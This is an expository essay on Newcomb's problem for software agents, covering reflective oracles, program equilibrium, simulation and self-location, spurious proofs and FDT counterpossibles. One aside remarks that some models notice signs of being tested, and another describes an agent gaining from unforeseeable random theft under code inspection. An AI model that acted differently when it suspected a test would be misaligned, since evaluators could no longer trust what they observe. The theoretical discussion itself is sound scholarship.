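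In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions from programs, including some that no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle takes a program and a probability p. It must answer yes if the program's chance of returning 1 is greater than p, and no if the chance is smaller. If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random. The programs can use the same oracle themselves.

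Suppose an agent asks the oracle whether its own chance of one-boxing is greater than 0.5. The agent takes both boxes if the answer is yes and one box if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the agent one-boxes with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q were greater than 0.5, the oracle would have to say yes every time. Then q would be 1, and the agent would never one-box.
- If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the oracle would have to say no every time. Then q would be 0, and the agent would always one-box.
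- If 1 − q is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random, and q = 0.5 fits.

The agent therefore one-boxes half the time, and the oracle's answer is not wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can be consistent in this way about every such question. An oracle for the halting problem wouldn't achieve this, because it would make ordinary programs predictable but not programs that could consult it.

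This solution makes the forecast consistent but not useful in Newcomb's problem. The oracle is exactly right about the agent's probability of each choice, but it can't predict the choice itself because each answer uses fresh randomness. If the predictor fills the box according to its own call to the oracle, its forecast matches the agent's choice half the time, whichever choice that is. R is then 0.5, just too low for EDT to favour one-boxing.

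Nobody could build a reflective oracle in full, either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that one of them is limit computable. This means that a program can produce approximations that converge on the oracle's answers, but there is no general way to tell how long to wait. The thesis also showed that reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem, because their random answers remove too much information.

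Their value is mainly theoretical. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all the players in a game the same oracle, so that they can reason about one another's strategies without an infinite regress. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a definition that also covers programs that may never stop. Answering a small, closed set of questions, however, takes no special machinery. Fallenstein and colleagues show that finding consistent answers to such a set amounts to finding an equilibrium of an ordinary game, as in the calculation above.

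### Two programs that run each other

An endless regress can arise even when neither program is contrary. Suppose each program in a Prisoner's Dilemma runs the other to see what it will do, then makes the same move. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes. Comparing source code avoids this, but only if the two programs are identical.

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld avoids the regress by making each program occasionally answer without looking. With a 10 percent chance of stopping, the program is:

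```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < 0.1:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded)
```

When two copies play, each level of simulation has a 0.1 chance of being the last. The average number of levels, counting the original program, is 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the chance of going beyond 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. The deepest run cooperates, the run above it copies that choice, and so on up to the top, so the two programs always cooperate.

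A program scores lower by always defecting against `grounded` than by cooperating with it. With the twins' payoffs from the last section, each program gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5. A program that always defects against `grounded` gets 5 points a tenth of the time and 2 the rest of the time, an average of 2.3. It would get 3 by cooperating. Defecting scores lower for any stopping chance below one third. A smaller chance makes `grounded` harder to exploit but lengthens the chain of simulations, and *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times among the drawbacks.

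The same device stops the regress between a predictor and a contrary agent, though it can't make the predictor accurate. Let the predictor forecast one-boxing without looking a tenth of the time, and otherwise run the agent and forecast what it does. Let the agent one-box without looking a tenth of the time, and otherwise run the predictor and do the opposite. If a is the chance that the agent one-boxes and f is the chance that the predictor forecasts it, then:

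f = 0.1 + 0.9 × a

a = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − f)

The solution is a ≈ 0.503 and f ≈ 0.552. If the agent and the predictor use separate random numbers, the forecast is correct for about 55 percent of one-boxers and 45 percent of two-boxers, and the average of these two rates is exactly 0.5. As the stopping chance shrinks, both a and f approach one half, which is the reflective oracle's answer.

Oesterheld's method also fails with three players. Each program would have to run two others, so with a stopping chance of 0.1, every run would start an average of 1.8 more, and the number of runs would tend to grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this with a shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence fixes the depth of the simulation at the start, and each program passes a shortened sequence to the programs it runs, so all the simulations stop at the same depth.

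An agent can avoid running the other program if it can prove what that program will do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, LaVictoire announced a paper, written with Barasz and others and published in 2014, about programs that cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.

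Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a proof-based program and a grounded one also cooperate with each other. Running a large neural network is routine, but finding proofs about one may be impossible in practice.

*Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, December 3, 2026) describes a proof-based program that searches for reasons to cooperate and to defect at the same time and acts on whichever it finds first. It cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the earlier programs would cooperate with anyone, while the new program's choice would depend on the order of its search. The program's conditions for cooperating and defecting came from a brute-force search, and its author gives no deeper rationale for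 them. Claude found a lemma needed to prove that the program cooperates with itself.

Kovarik and colleagues have the two agents watch a simulation together instead of simulating each other separately. Before the agents choose, a device shows them a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated agents have first watched a simulation too, and so on. At every level, there is a small chance, say 1 percent, that the device shows no simulation and the agents must choose immediately. At 1 percent, there are 100 levels on average, counting the real encounter.

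A single simulation would not produce cooperation. Agents who had watched one would know that they were real and that nothing they did could affect the other's choice, so they would defect. With nested simulations, an agent can't tell whether it is real or in a simulation that other agents are watching. Suppose both agents cooperate as long as every simulation they have seen shows cooperation, and defect otherwise. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that defects has a 1 percent chance of being real, in which case it gains 2 points. Otherwise, it causes the real agents to defect and loses 1 point, so cooperating is better. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, with a 1 percent chance of stopping after each round.

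A contrary agent can watch the latest simulation of itself and do the opposite without causing a paradox here. It cooperates at one level, defects at the next, and keeps alternating. This is consistent because each agent has seen one more simulation than the agent it is watching, so their inputs differ. For the same reason, the simulation it watches is not an exact forecast of its own choice.

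## If the predictor runs a copy, is it still Newcomb's problem?

Rerunning a program is the most accurate way to predict it, but a critic can reply that this makes the predictor possible only by changing the problem. The argument for two-boxing assumes that the predictor has already filled the boxes when you choose. If the predictor runs a copy of you, the copy goes through the same reasoning but chooses first, and its choice determines whether the predictor fills the opaque box. Unless you can tell which run you are, you can't be sure that the contents are already settled.

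The critic can then argue that nobody can predict you almost perfectly without running a copy of you, but that if the predictor does run one, EDT and CDT no longer disagree, because taking one box may cause the million to be there. This objection applies to a simulated person as much as to a program, so it is separate from the objection that using a software agent replaces Newcomb's problem with a different one.

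### You may be the copy

David Lewis, one of the founders of causal decision theory, came close to this idea in 1979. He suggested that the best way to predict whether he would take his thousand was to make a replica of him, put it in a replica of his predicament and watch what it did. Neal quotes the passage and finds it strange that writers could describe such a prediction without noticing that the chooser might be the replica. Neal wrote a paper on this point himself in about 1986, as he recalled twenty years later, but the journal *Mind* rejected it.

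Aaronson thought of the idea independently around 2002. His 2005 blog post defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a predictor that can do this contains a second you. Pinching yourself won't reveal which one you are, because the copy pinches itself too. In 2013, Aaronson described the two as "tethered together", separated in space and time but with common interests. One-boxing then requires no backward causation, because if you are the simulation, your decision has an ordinary causal effect on what the predictor does.

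Jeff Erickson, commenting on the post, joked that he would assume he was the simulation and take one box, so that the real Erickson could take both. Aaronson replied that the real Erickson would also take one box, since he is in effect the same person as the simulation.

The argument also answers a point Nozick made for two-boxing. Nozick argued that if a friend could see into both boxes, you know the friend would want you to take both, so you should take both. Neal replied that if you are the simulation, the friend may not be there at all. A friend who was there and understood the situation would tell you to take one box.

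### How small a chance is enough?

Neal worked out the payoffs in his 2026 paper. All the money goes to the original, whichever run you are:

| | You are the original; the copy took one | You are the original; the copy took both | You are the copy; the original will take one | You are the copy; the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
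| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are the original, taking one box costs $1,000 whatever the copy did. If you are the copy, it gains the original $1,000,000 whatever the original goes on to do. Neither option dominates the other, so CDT has to weigh them. Let c be your credence, or degree of belief, that you are the copy. The expected causal gain from taking one box instead of both is:

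c × $1,000,000 − (1 − c) × $1,000

The expected gain from one-boxing is positive whenever c, your credence that you are the copy, is greater than 1/1001. At even odds, the gain is $499,500. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing unless you are almost certain that you are the original.

The predictor's accuracy, R, doesn't appear in this sum, but it does in the EDT calculation, where the gain at even odds is $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, that is about twice the CDT figure, because EDT also counts your choice as evidence about the other run. The two figures are equal when R is 0.5, because your choice is then no evidence about the other run.

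The earlier calculations for CDT assumed that the agent knows it is the original, and some of the verdicts change if it doesn't. For example, suppose the predictor runs the agent once with a different seed, and the agent knows its own probability of one-boxing. Under both theories, it should take both boxes if it knows it is the original, but only one if it is equally likely to be the predictor's run.

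Neal allows two descriptions of the result. The first is that a chooser who may be a simulation isn't in Newcomb's problem, because she doesn't know that the boxes are already filled. Neal would then say that the problem is impossible at very high accuracy. The second is that the case is a genuine Newcomb's problem, and CDT recommends one box. Either way, he thinks, EDT loses some of its support, because one-boxing seems most attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect, and CDT recommends it there too. But he doesn't dismiss the problem entirely, since he thinks forecasts based on group statistics still create a real conflict.

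### What the copy has to be like

The calculation assumes that the copy has the same viewpoint as the original, that neither can tell which it is, and that the copy wants the original to win money. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. The copy will probably stop running soon after it chooses, and if it cares only about itself, its choice doesn't affect anything it cares about. An agent that can't tell which it is should then choose as though it were the original. CDT recommends both boxes and EDT recommends one, as in the standard problem.

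Neal doubts that such indifference is even coherent. Who you are changes from minute to minute, he argues, so someone unconcerned about a near-duplicate would have no reason to care about her own future self. That may be a fair point about people, but it is less convincing about agents in general, since a programmer can restrict an agent's goal however she likes. An agent with the goal of maximising the balance of a named bank account wants the same thing in both runs. If its goal is to maximise a reward signal that its own run receives, the copy has no stake in the boxes, and the conflict between the theories remains. (People can also avoid the issue. Neal pointed out that you might have meant to give the money to charity all along, and then it hardly matters which of you is real.)

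For Neal, it matters whether the copy is conscious. He assumes functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed simulation of you would be conscious too. Someone who rejects functionalism can say the simulation is a "zombie", which behaves like you but experiences nothing. In that case, you know you are the original because you have experiences. Neal thinks a forecast made by running a zombie should count as an ordinary statistical forecast, which for him means taking both boxes.

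A program can hardly use this escape. If a program and its exact copy run on the same kind of computer, it is hard to see how one could be conscious and the other not, so neither could use its consciousness to tell which it was. The argument seems to need only an agent that has beliefs about its location in the world and acts on them. A program could store a value for c and compare the two sides of the sum above without being conscious. The short program that checks `misses` stores no such value, so uncertainty about its location doesn't affect its choice.

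### How likely are you to be the copy?

Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities to self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about which of several positions you occupy. Aaronson adapts an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while you are under anaesthetic. If it lands tails, she wakes you in a white room. If it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each one in an identical white room. Many people say you should still think heads and tails equally likely when you wake.

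Now suppose she paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue, and you wake in a white one. If you would have said 50/50 in the first case, you must think tails overwhelmingly likely in this one, because after heads you would probably have woken in a blue room. To get 50/50 in the second case, you would have to favour heads by 1,000 to 1 in the first. Many people find both results absurd, but nobody can consistently answer 50/50 in both cases.

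Newcomb's problem is much less sensitive to this dispute, because the threshold for c is so low. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75 percent of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent and follows the copy's choice. The agent runs once after heads and twice after tails, counting the copy. Halfing keeps the probability of tails at one half and splits it between the two runs, so c is 1/4. Thirding gives equal credence to each of the three runs, so c is 1/3. CDT favours one-boxing by $249,250 under halfing and by about $332,667 under thirding.

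The choice between thirding and halfing matters only for very weak predictors. Suppose the predictor runs a copy with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, so R = (1 + s) / 2. Under thirding, c = s / (1 + s), and CDT favours one-boxing when s is above 1/1000. This means R is above 0.5005, the same threshold as under EDT. Under halfing, c = s / 2, and the threshold for R rises to about 0.501.

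Neal sets aside the further possibility that the whole scenario is a simulation with no original and no prize. Software agents could realistically face this, since developers run many tests in which nothing is at stake. But neither choice has any effect in such a run, so the possibility adds nothing to the expected value of either one. CDT still recommends taking one box as long as you are more than a thousandth as likely to be the copy as to be the original.

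### When can CDT match the best advance policy?

Cooper and colleagues asked whether the same approach would work beyond Newcomb's problem. They looked for beliefs about location that would lead CDT to the policy an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. They judge policies evidentially, by what to expect given that the agent follows them. In their model, a predictor or twin has a dependence function, which takes the agent's probability for each act and returns the predictor's or twin's probabilities. They count CDT as supporting a policy if the policy is ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it.

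The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already proved in 1997 that, under thirding, the best advance policy is always ratifiable if the other parties are exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extended this to parties that resemble the agent less closely:

| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulated runs can reproduce the problem exactly, and the best advance policy is ratifiable |
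| Continuous | Models with more and more simulated runs approximate the problem, and some sequence of ratifiable policies in those models converges on the best ones |
| Differentiable | The best advance policy is ratifiable, with beliefs based on how the other party responds to small changes in the agent's policy |
| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs about location make the best advance policy ratifiable |

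In the last result, "reasonable" has a precise meaning. If an exact copy of the agent might exist, the agent must give some credence to being that copy. It must also think that, in that position, its act makes the copy more likely to act the same way. It must give no credence to positions that could never occur.

Some rules for filling the box are discontinuous. Under Nozick's rule, the slightest randomising empties the box. Under another such rule, the predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing from its code and fills the box only if that probability is at least one half. The positive theorems don't cover either rule, though CDT may still support the best policy in a particular case.

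Even where the theorems apply, they show only that the best policy is ratifiable, and worse policies may be ratifiable too. In the twins' dilemma described earlier, Theodora decides twice, each time as if she had sampled Dorothea's choice three times. Dorothea could therefore be in any of six simulations or be the real Dorothea, so her credence that she is in a simulation is 6/7. Cooper and colleagues found three ratifiable policies: never cooperating, cooperating about 36 percent of the time and cooperating about 88 percent of the time. These earn about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19 points respectively. Of all possible policies, the third is the best and the second is the worst.

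Newcomb's problem has the same defect if the predictor runs three copies and follows the majority. The best policy is to take one box nearly every time, and Neal showed that CDT supports it. But suppose you expect every run to take both boxes. If you are a copy, your one vote can't change the majority, and if you are the original, taking one box loses $1,000. Always taking both boxes is therefore also ratifiable, and an agent that settles on it gets only $1,000.

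The theorems also require each run to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with a game in which an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or decline. The predictor first runs a copy of the agent and puts $3 in the box the copy doesn't take, or in a random box if the copy declines. If the two runs toss separate coins to pick a box, the original gains 50 cents on average, and CDT supports this policy. If they share their random numbers, they always pick the same box and the original loses its dollar, so the best policy is to decline. But a CDT agent that expects both runs to decline sees an even chance of getting $3 for $1, so it buys a box.

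A replay with the same seed creates this situation, so the theorems don't cover the most accurate way to predict a program that randomises. CDT still recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem with a single replay, because the gain and the loss in Neal's table don't depend on what the other run does.

### Which forecasts leave a real conflict?

The objection depends on the predictor running the agent, and many forecasts don't involve that. Wolfgang, a commenter on Aaronson's post, pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast which box you will pick, which might depend on only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could base the choice on any feeling or memory, so the predictor would have to be able to predict those too. He had already told Wolfgang that he was defining a complete emulation as anything that can predict your behaviour. Cooper and colleagues mention a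 similar view, that an agent should identify with any prediction that is sure to match its action, even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate it.

This extends the argument to every perfect predictor, but at a cost. An agent that knows the predictor searched for a proof about its code has good reason to think that it isn't that search, since it is weighing up options and the search did nothing of the kind. To identify with the search anyway, it would have to set aside ordinary evidence about where it is. Without that step, and for an agent that wants the original to win money and knows how the predictor works, the theories recommend:

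| How the predictor makes its forecast | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one copy that the agent cannot tell from itself | One box | One box |
| Proves from the code what the agent will do | Both boxes | One box |
| Reads the agent's internal state before it reasons | Both boxes | One box, if R is above 0.5005 |
| Uses a simpler model or group statistics | Both boxes | One box, if R is above 0.5005 |
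| Follows the majority of many trial runs | Depends on how evenly the agent expects the runs to divide | One box, if its choice is good evidence about the majority |

Reading an agent's internal state may be the clearest software case of a real conflict between EDT and CDT. An operator could pause the agent before it starts to reason, apply a probe, fill the box and let the agent continue. The agent runs only once, so it can't be a simulated copy, and several paragraphs into its reasoning it knows that the operator has already taken the reading. If a probe did as well on Newcomb's problem as the probes described earlier did on tool calls, and the agent couldn't detect the same signal in itself, EDT and CDT would lead to different choices.

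Trial runs are harder to classify. Suppose a tester puts the problem to an agent 201 times, erases its memory after each answer, and fills the box according to the majority. The agent may well be in one of the trials, but its answer affects the box only if the other 200 are evenly split. If the agent thinks its runs nearly always agree, but doesn't know on which choice, it has practically no chance of breaking a tie. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, while EDT recommends taking one because the agent's choice is strong evidence about the majority. If the agent instead thinks every possible split of the runs is equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 200, which is high enough for CDT to recommend one box too.

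Evidence about location can restore the conflict even if the predictor does run a full copy. From even odds, c falls below 1/1001 only if the agent sees something more than 1,000 times as likely for the original as for the copy. A clock showing a time after the predictor filled the box might seem to qualify. In an exact replay, however, the copy's clock shows the same time, so an agent that knows this learns nothing from it. The evidence has to be something that the operator failed to reproduce, or chose not to. (Some models notice signs that they are being tested, which would be evidence of being the copy.)

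If the operator labels the two runs truthfully, a CDT agent that cares about the original's winnings will take one box when labelled as the copy and both when labelled as the original. The original then collects $1,001,000. Erickson's plan works after all, but the predictor is wrong about every such agent. Cooper and colleagues describe the reverse difficulty in a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who wear differently coloured shoes. The twins still choose alike, but each knows which one she is, and CDT may then be unable to support the best advance policy. Similarly, if an agent's reasoning leads it to choose the same way under either label, the forecast remains accurate. The original then faces the standard problem, because it knows the predictor has already filled the boxes, and its choice is still evidence of what the copy chose.

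## Does it make sense to ask what a fixed program should choose?

A program's code, inputs and random numbers determine what it returns, so an operator can replay it exactly. A critic can use this to object that if the program returns "one box", then the sentence "if this program had taken both boxes, it would have left with $1,000" describes something that could not have happened. Weighing the two options then looks as pointless as asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 added up to 7337.

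The objection is weaker for people. Even if physics is deterministic, someone who took one box could have taken both if her past had been slightly different, or if a neuron had fired in violation of the laws of nature. Such a world is far-fetched but not contradictory. But a program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact that no change to the past would alter. A hardware fault might make the computer take both boxes, but the program would still be one that returns "one box".

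### Is there anything left to decide?

Mackie's objection that a predictable chooser has nothing to decide seems stronger when the chooser is a program, since nobody asks what a finished circuit ought to output. If the objection is right, Newcomb's problem has no answer.

Compatibilists, who think that determinism and choice can coexist, reply that the program arrives at its output by deliberating. Suppose a program estimates what each option is worth and returns the better one. It can return only one answer, but which one depends on the comparison, and the same code might return something else if the prizes were different. A predictor may know the result first, but the result isn't available to the program until it has compared the options.

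The compatibilist can also point to calculators. A calculator can display only one number for a given sum, but it is still faulty if it shows 7337 for 6288 + 1048. We can likewise ask whether a program compares its options correctly, even though the comparison could not have come out differently. We can't ask this about a program that consists only of `return "one box"`, because it compares nothing. The only sensible question is whether someone should have written it.

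The critic's argument would also make most planning by software meaningless. A chess program that doesn't randomise can play only one move in a given position, but it finds that move by working out what would happen if it played others. Those other moves are logically impossible for it, so by the critic's argument the comparison is meaningless. The chess program can compare moves without trouble because it simulates the board and not itself. An agent that reasons about its own code can go badly wrong, even in a choice that involves no predictor.

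### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent and its surroundings are two short programs that can refer to each other's code:

```
def universe():
    return agent()

def agent():
    for x, y in proved_payoffs():
        if x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

`universe` pays the agent the amount it takes. `proved_payoffs` searches all proofs up to some length for sentences of the form "if the agent takes $5, it gets x, and if it takes $10, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof that taking $5 pays more, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10.

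You would expect this agent to take $10. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes $5:

1. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes $5.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent took $5 and got $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent didn't take $10, and in standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.
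4. So if S were provable, it would be true. The agent can prove this too, because it has its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no mistake, and S is true, but only because the agent takes $5. More thinking wouldn't help the agent, because S stays true as long as the agent acts on it.

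The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent takes both boxes if it can prove that this pays more, and one box otherwise. If it can prove that the predictor is always right, the steps above let it prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. It therefore takes both boxes, although it would have received $1,000,000 for taking one.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because $10 is the default and only a proof can make the agent take $5. An agent that tried the shortest proofs first, and acted on the first one that compared the two options, would take $10, since it is easy to prove what `universe` pays. But if `universe` did the same thing through complicated code, the shortest proof could be spurious.

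Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem often remains even if the agent is uncertain about its own actions because its hardware might fail. An agent that is 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble within that 95 percent. Uncertainty can also make the agent imagine the wrong consequences. Suppose an agent is confident that it will take the path on the left, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster because it imagines itself broken on that path, and it may always go left for this reason without learning where either path leads.

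Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, at moments it can't foresee. It will soon learn that taking $10 pays $10, but it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. She might gain from an occasional random theft, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off, but she wouldn't get the job if she stole as a rule. Similarly, an agent that nearly always takes one box would find that an unforeseen lapse into two-boxing usually pays $1,001,000, and would wrongly conclude that it should take both boxes as a rule.

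People have no trouble taking $10 over $5. If you imagine having taken the $5, you might think you would have had to be blind, but you still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that people do something here when they decide that nobody yet knows how to formalise.

### What FDT asks the agent to suppose

FDT tries to say what an agent should suppose about the options it doesn't take: that its decision procedure gives a different output wherever it is run. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent picks the option *a* that maximises:

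expected utility, given do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed, and G for a graph of which facts depend on which. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the calculation the agent is now performing. The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and then following the effects through the graph.

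Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs an exact copy of the agent. If the agent sets the output to "one box", both the prediction and its own action become "one box", and it gets $1,000,000. If it sets the output to "both boxes", it gets $1,000. The five-and-ten problem is just as easy, because setting the output to 10 makes `universe` return 10.

FDT doesn't always agree with EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking is evidence of cancer, but the lesion doesn't run the smoker's decision procedure, so FDT ignores the correlation, as CDT does. One correspondent told MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked) that FDT's real contribution was to show how to state problems with good predictors correctly, by intervening on the algorithm instead of the action, so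 that standard methods could solve them.

The difficulty is specifying the graph G. At least one of the outputs the agent considers is mathematically impossible, and G has to specify what else would be different if it occurred. An exact copy's output would presumably change too, but it is less clear whether the same is true of a program that does the same thing in another programming language, or a simplified model that agrees with the agent 95 percent of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has shown how to work out such dependencies, and suggest that this may be the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

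Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. On the standard account, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the possible worlds most like ours where its first part holds. An impossible "if" clause holds in no possible world, so every counterpossible is trivially true. "If the program had taken both boxes, it would have got $1,000" is true, but so is the same sentence with $1,001,000. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, accept that a full statement of FDT needs non-trivial counterpossibles. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, counts the lack of a satisfactory account of these among the main challenges to the theory. Soares and Fallenstein argue that any general theory of decision for agents that are part of their own environment will need such an account. They discuss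 one attempt based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs. The five-and-ten problem shows how the proof-based attempt can go wrong.

### Can anyone supply the missing counterfactuals?

In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026), Jessica Taylor (jessicata) argues that the problem has no solution because it isn't well posed. If a program halts, a system such as PA or ZFC can prove what it returns, since a record of the run can be turned into a proof. A "computational logical counterfactual" supposes that the program returns something else. But adding this supposition to PA produces a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including that two-boxing pays $1,000, that it pays $1,001,000, and that it pays nothing.

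Taylor thinks that these counterfactuals don't exist, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined and cannot be adequately formalised. She is objecting to Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, not to related proposals such as updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends doing whatever your earlier self would have wanted to commit to. She also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical.

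A contradiction does arise, but only if we add the false statement and keep everything else. Readers of an earlier critique by Taylor, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), had suggested changing something else as well. In that post, a robot learns that its source code is A and takes action X. Later, it wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. One commenter answered that its code would then have been A′, a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this situation. This is not contradictory, because A′ is a possible program.

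Taylor accepted this as a version of her own second alternative, on which an agent's source code depends on its policy. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had different code, so it would never have seen that its code was A. Supposing that it took Y therefore means supposing a different past, because someone must have written that different code. Her first alternative was to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. On this view, the agent considers several options only because it hasn't yet worked out which one it will take. This avoids impossible worlds but not spurious proofs.

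Another commenter doubted that considering only consistent worlds would lead to good decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and has learned that left yields 10 and right yields 5. A world where its code makes it go right anyway might be very different from ours, and going right might yield 100 there. The agent could then go right in our world for no good reason. Taylor replied that imagining the same optimising code going right is even stranger, but she agreed that she had not fully worked out her alternative.

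A third commenter pointed out that we can usually choose which facts to edit, and that different edits can give different answers. The commenter saw this as freedom for the designer, but in Newcomb's problem the theories disagree about which facts to edit. Suppose the code had been A′ from the start. The predictor would have copied A′, so two-boxing would have paid $1,000. Suppose instead that A changed to A′ only after the predictor had copied it. The forecast would still have been based on A, so two-boxing would have paid $1,000 more than one-boxing. Both suppositions are consistent, so we can't choose between them on consistency alone.

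The same gap appears in a parable by transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*. A robot on a space station launches pizzas to customers and promises to use the shortest route. It sends one pizza by a route that takes an hour, and the customer sues, using a simulation of the launch to show that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot objects that a more realistic simulation would include the whole station and the robot's own programming, and that no accurate simulation of that kind could show it choosing the other route. The judge accepts the customer's simulation. Other robots have tried to plan with the full simulation, but they see only a simulated robot starting a simulation, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

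The limited simulation is useful because it leaves out the planner, which is enough for the pizza example and the five-and-ten problem. In Newcomb's problem, though, the predictor may contain a second run of the planner, and leaving out the first run doesn't determine how to treat the second. CDT keeps the second run fixed, while FDT changes both runs.

Taylor's criticism is therefore more damaging to FDT as a general theory than to its answer in the simplest case. If the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, FDT's supporters can stipulate that the copy's output changes with the agent's, but they have no agreed rule for forecasts from partial models or statistics. Some are still looking for one. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the "do" operation for logical statements. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* ignores logical counterfactuals and adopts a working criterion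 for when two algorithms are equivalent.

### How EDT and CDT avoid the difficulty

Newcomb's problem is a conflict between EDT and CDT, and neither theory has to imagine a program returning something it doesn't return.

EDT evaluates an option by what the agent should expect if it turns out to take that option. While the agent is still deliberating, it can give both options some probability, just as you can be unsure of a distant digit of pi although only one answer is possible. The method fails if the agent works out its choice too early. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act, which is 0/0 if the agent is certain it won't perform the act. Limited computing time helps to prevent this early certainty, as does Nesov's rule that an agent should do something else if it proves in advance what it will do. One of Taylor's commenters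 suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division, so that they could have values even for acts the agent is sure it won't perform.

An agent using CDT considers what would happen if its physical act were different. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) models this with equations that describe how each variable depends on others. To suppose that an agent acts differently, you delete the equation for the act and put the new act into the other equations. Anything that doesn't depend on the act stays the same, including the agent's code and a forecast already made. The result is a machine that takes both boxes while running a program that returns "one box", which is odd but not contradictory. This method also avoids the cosmic ray problem, because deleting an equation doesn't add damage to the agent's circuits.

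Determinism can still cause trouble for CDT, because it is hard to say what else would have been different if a determined act had not occurred. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers agents who know the consequences of their choice in advance. He argues that such cases pose no new problem for CDT, and that some of the difficulties come from our theories of what it means to suppose that things had gone differently.

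Both theories need a model that separates the act from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we supply this separation without noticing when we describe a decision problem from outside. We picture a world with a gap for the agent and try different agents in it. An agent inside the world has to work out for itself where to draw that separation.

### Which program should one build?

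Someone outside the problem, such as the programmer, can ask which program to put in the gap. She can write either `return "one box"` or `return "both boxes"`. If she writes the program before the predictor examines it, her choice causally affects the forecast. With an accuracy of 0.9, a one-boxing program earns an average of $900,000 and a two-boxing program $101,000. These are the same figures as for the two acts under EDT, but here they also hold under CDT, so she should write the one-boxing program according to both theories.

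The programmer faces Newcomb's problem herself if the predictor fills the box before she writes anything, using a record of her earlier programs. Her choice is then evidence about the forecast but has no effect on it.

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory performs better than another without defining good performance. He measures a theory by how well agents would do on average if it were imposed on the whole population, for example through education. This is close to the programmer's question, and in Newcomb's problem the answer to both depends on timing. Imposing one-boxing before the forecasts would make people richer, but imposing it afterwards would cost each of them $1,000.

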